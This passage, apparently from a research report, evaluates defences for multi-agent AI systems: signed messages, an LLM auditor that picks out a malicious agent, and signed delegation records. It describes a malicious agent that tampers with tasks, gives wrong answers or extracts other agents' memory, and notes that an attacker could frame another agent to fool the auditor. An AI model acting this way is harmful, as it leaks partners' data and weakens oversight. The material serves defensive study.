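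The four attack types that the signatures caught all changed something the signatures covered, such as the user's original task or the record of completed work. The next agent could reject the altered message straight away, so the system could stop these attacks as well as help investigate them. In the other nine types, the malicious agent followed the protocol and signed its messages correctly, so only the language model could detect the attack. For example, the agent might give a wrong answer or ask another agent to reveal its memory.

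With agents running gpt-6.1-sol, a request for another agent's memory extracted 94% of the relevant past tasks when the malicious agent took part. The auditor correctly identified the malicious agent every time, but only after the leak. Identifying it is useful because the other organisations can then exclude it from future work.

The auditor's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. With instructions adapted from earlier research on finding honest mistakes, the model identified the malicious agent in 64% of cases, averaged over seven types of attack. For memory extraction the rate was only 14%, worse than picking one of the four agents at random. New instructions that described what an attacker might want raised the average to 96%. Adding a short description of each attack raised it only to 97%.

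Those instructions also told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none stood out. Laws and colleagues expect users to call the auditor only when they already suspect an attack, so the test did not measure a false positive rate for harmless tasks. If a task failed because of an honest mistake, this auditor would still name an agent as malicious. An organisation that excluded agents on this evidence alone could lose legitimate partners.

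The 97% comes from a static test, since the attacks were taken from runs without the auditor and none tried to mislead it. Like any judge that reads the full record, the auditor reads text the attacker wrote, so an attacker who knew about the auditor could try to make another agent look responsible.

Signed records help investigators even without a language model. In Liu and Yu's (2026) *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the software hosting each agent signs a digest of whatever the agent releases. When one organisation's agent delegates to another's, both organisations sign the handover, so an attacker who steals the second organisation's key can't pretend that the first authorised the work. In a trial with live agents, all 30 genuine tasks passed the checks, and a false claim signed with only the second organisation's key failed. The extra evidence increased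 the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

Liu and Yu say explicitly that this doesn't prevent prompt injection or show that an output is safe. The signature helps an investigator work out where a harmful output came from and which permissions to cancel, but stopping its release would require a separate check beforehand.
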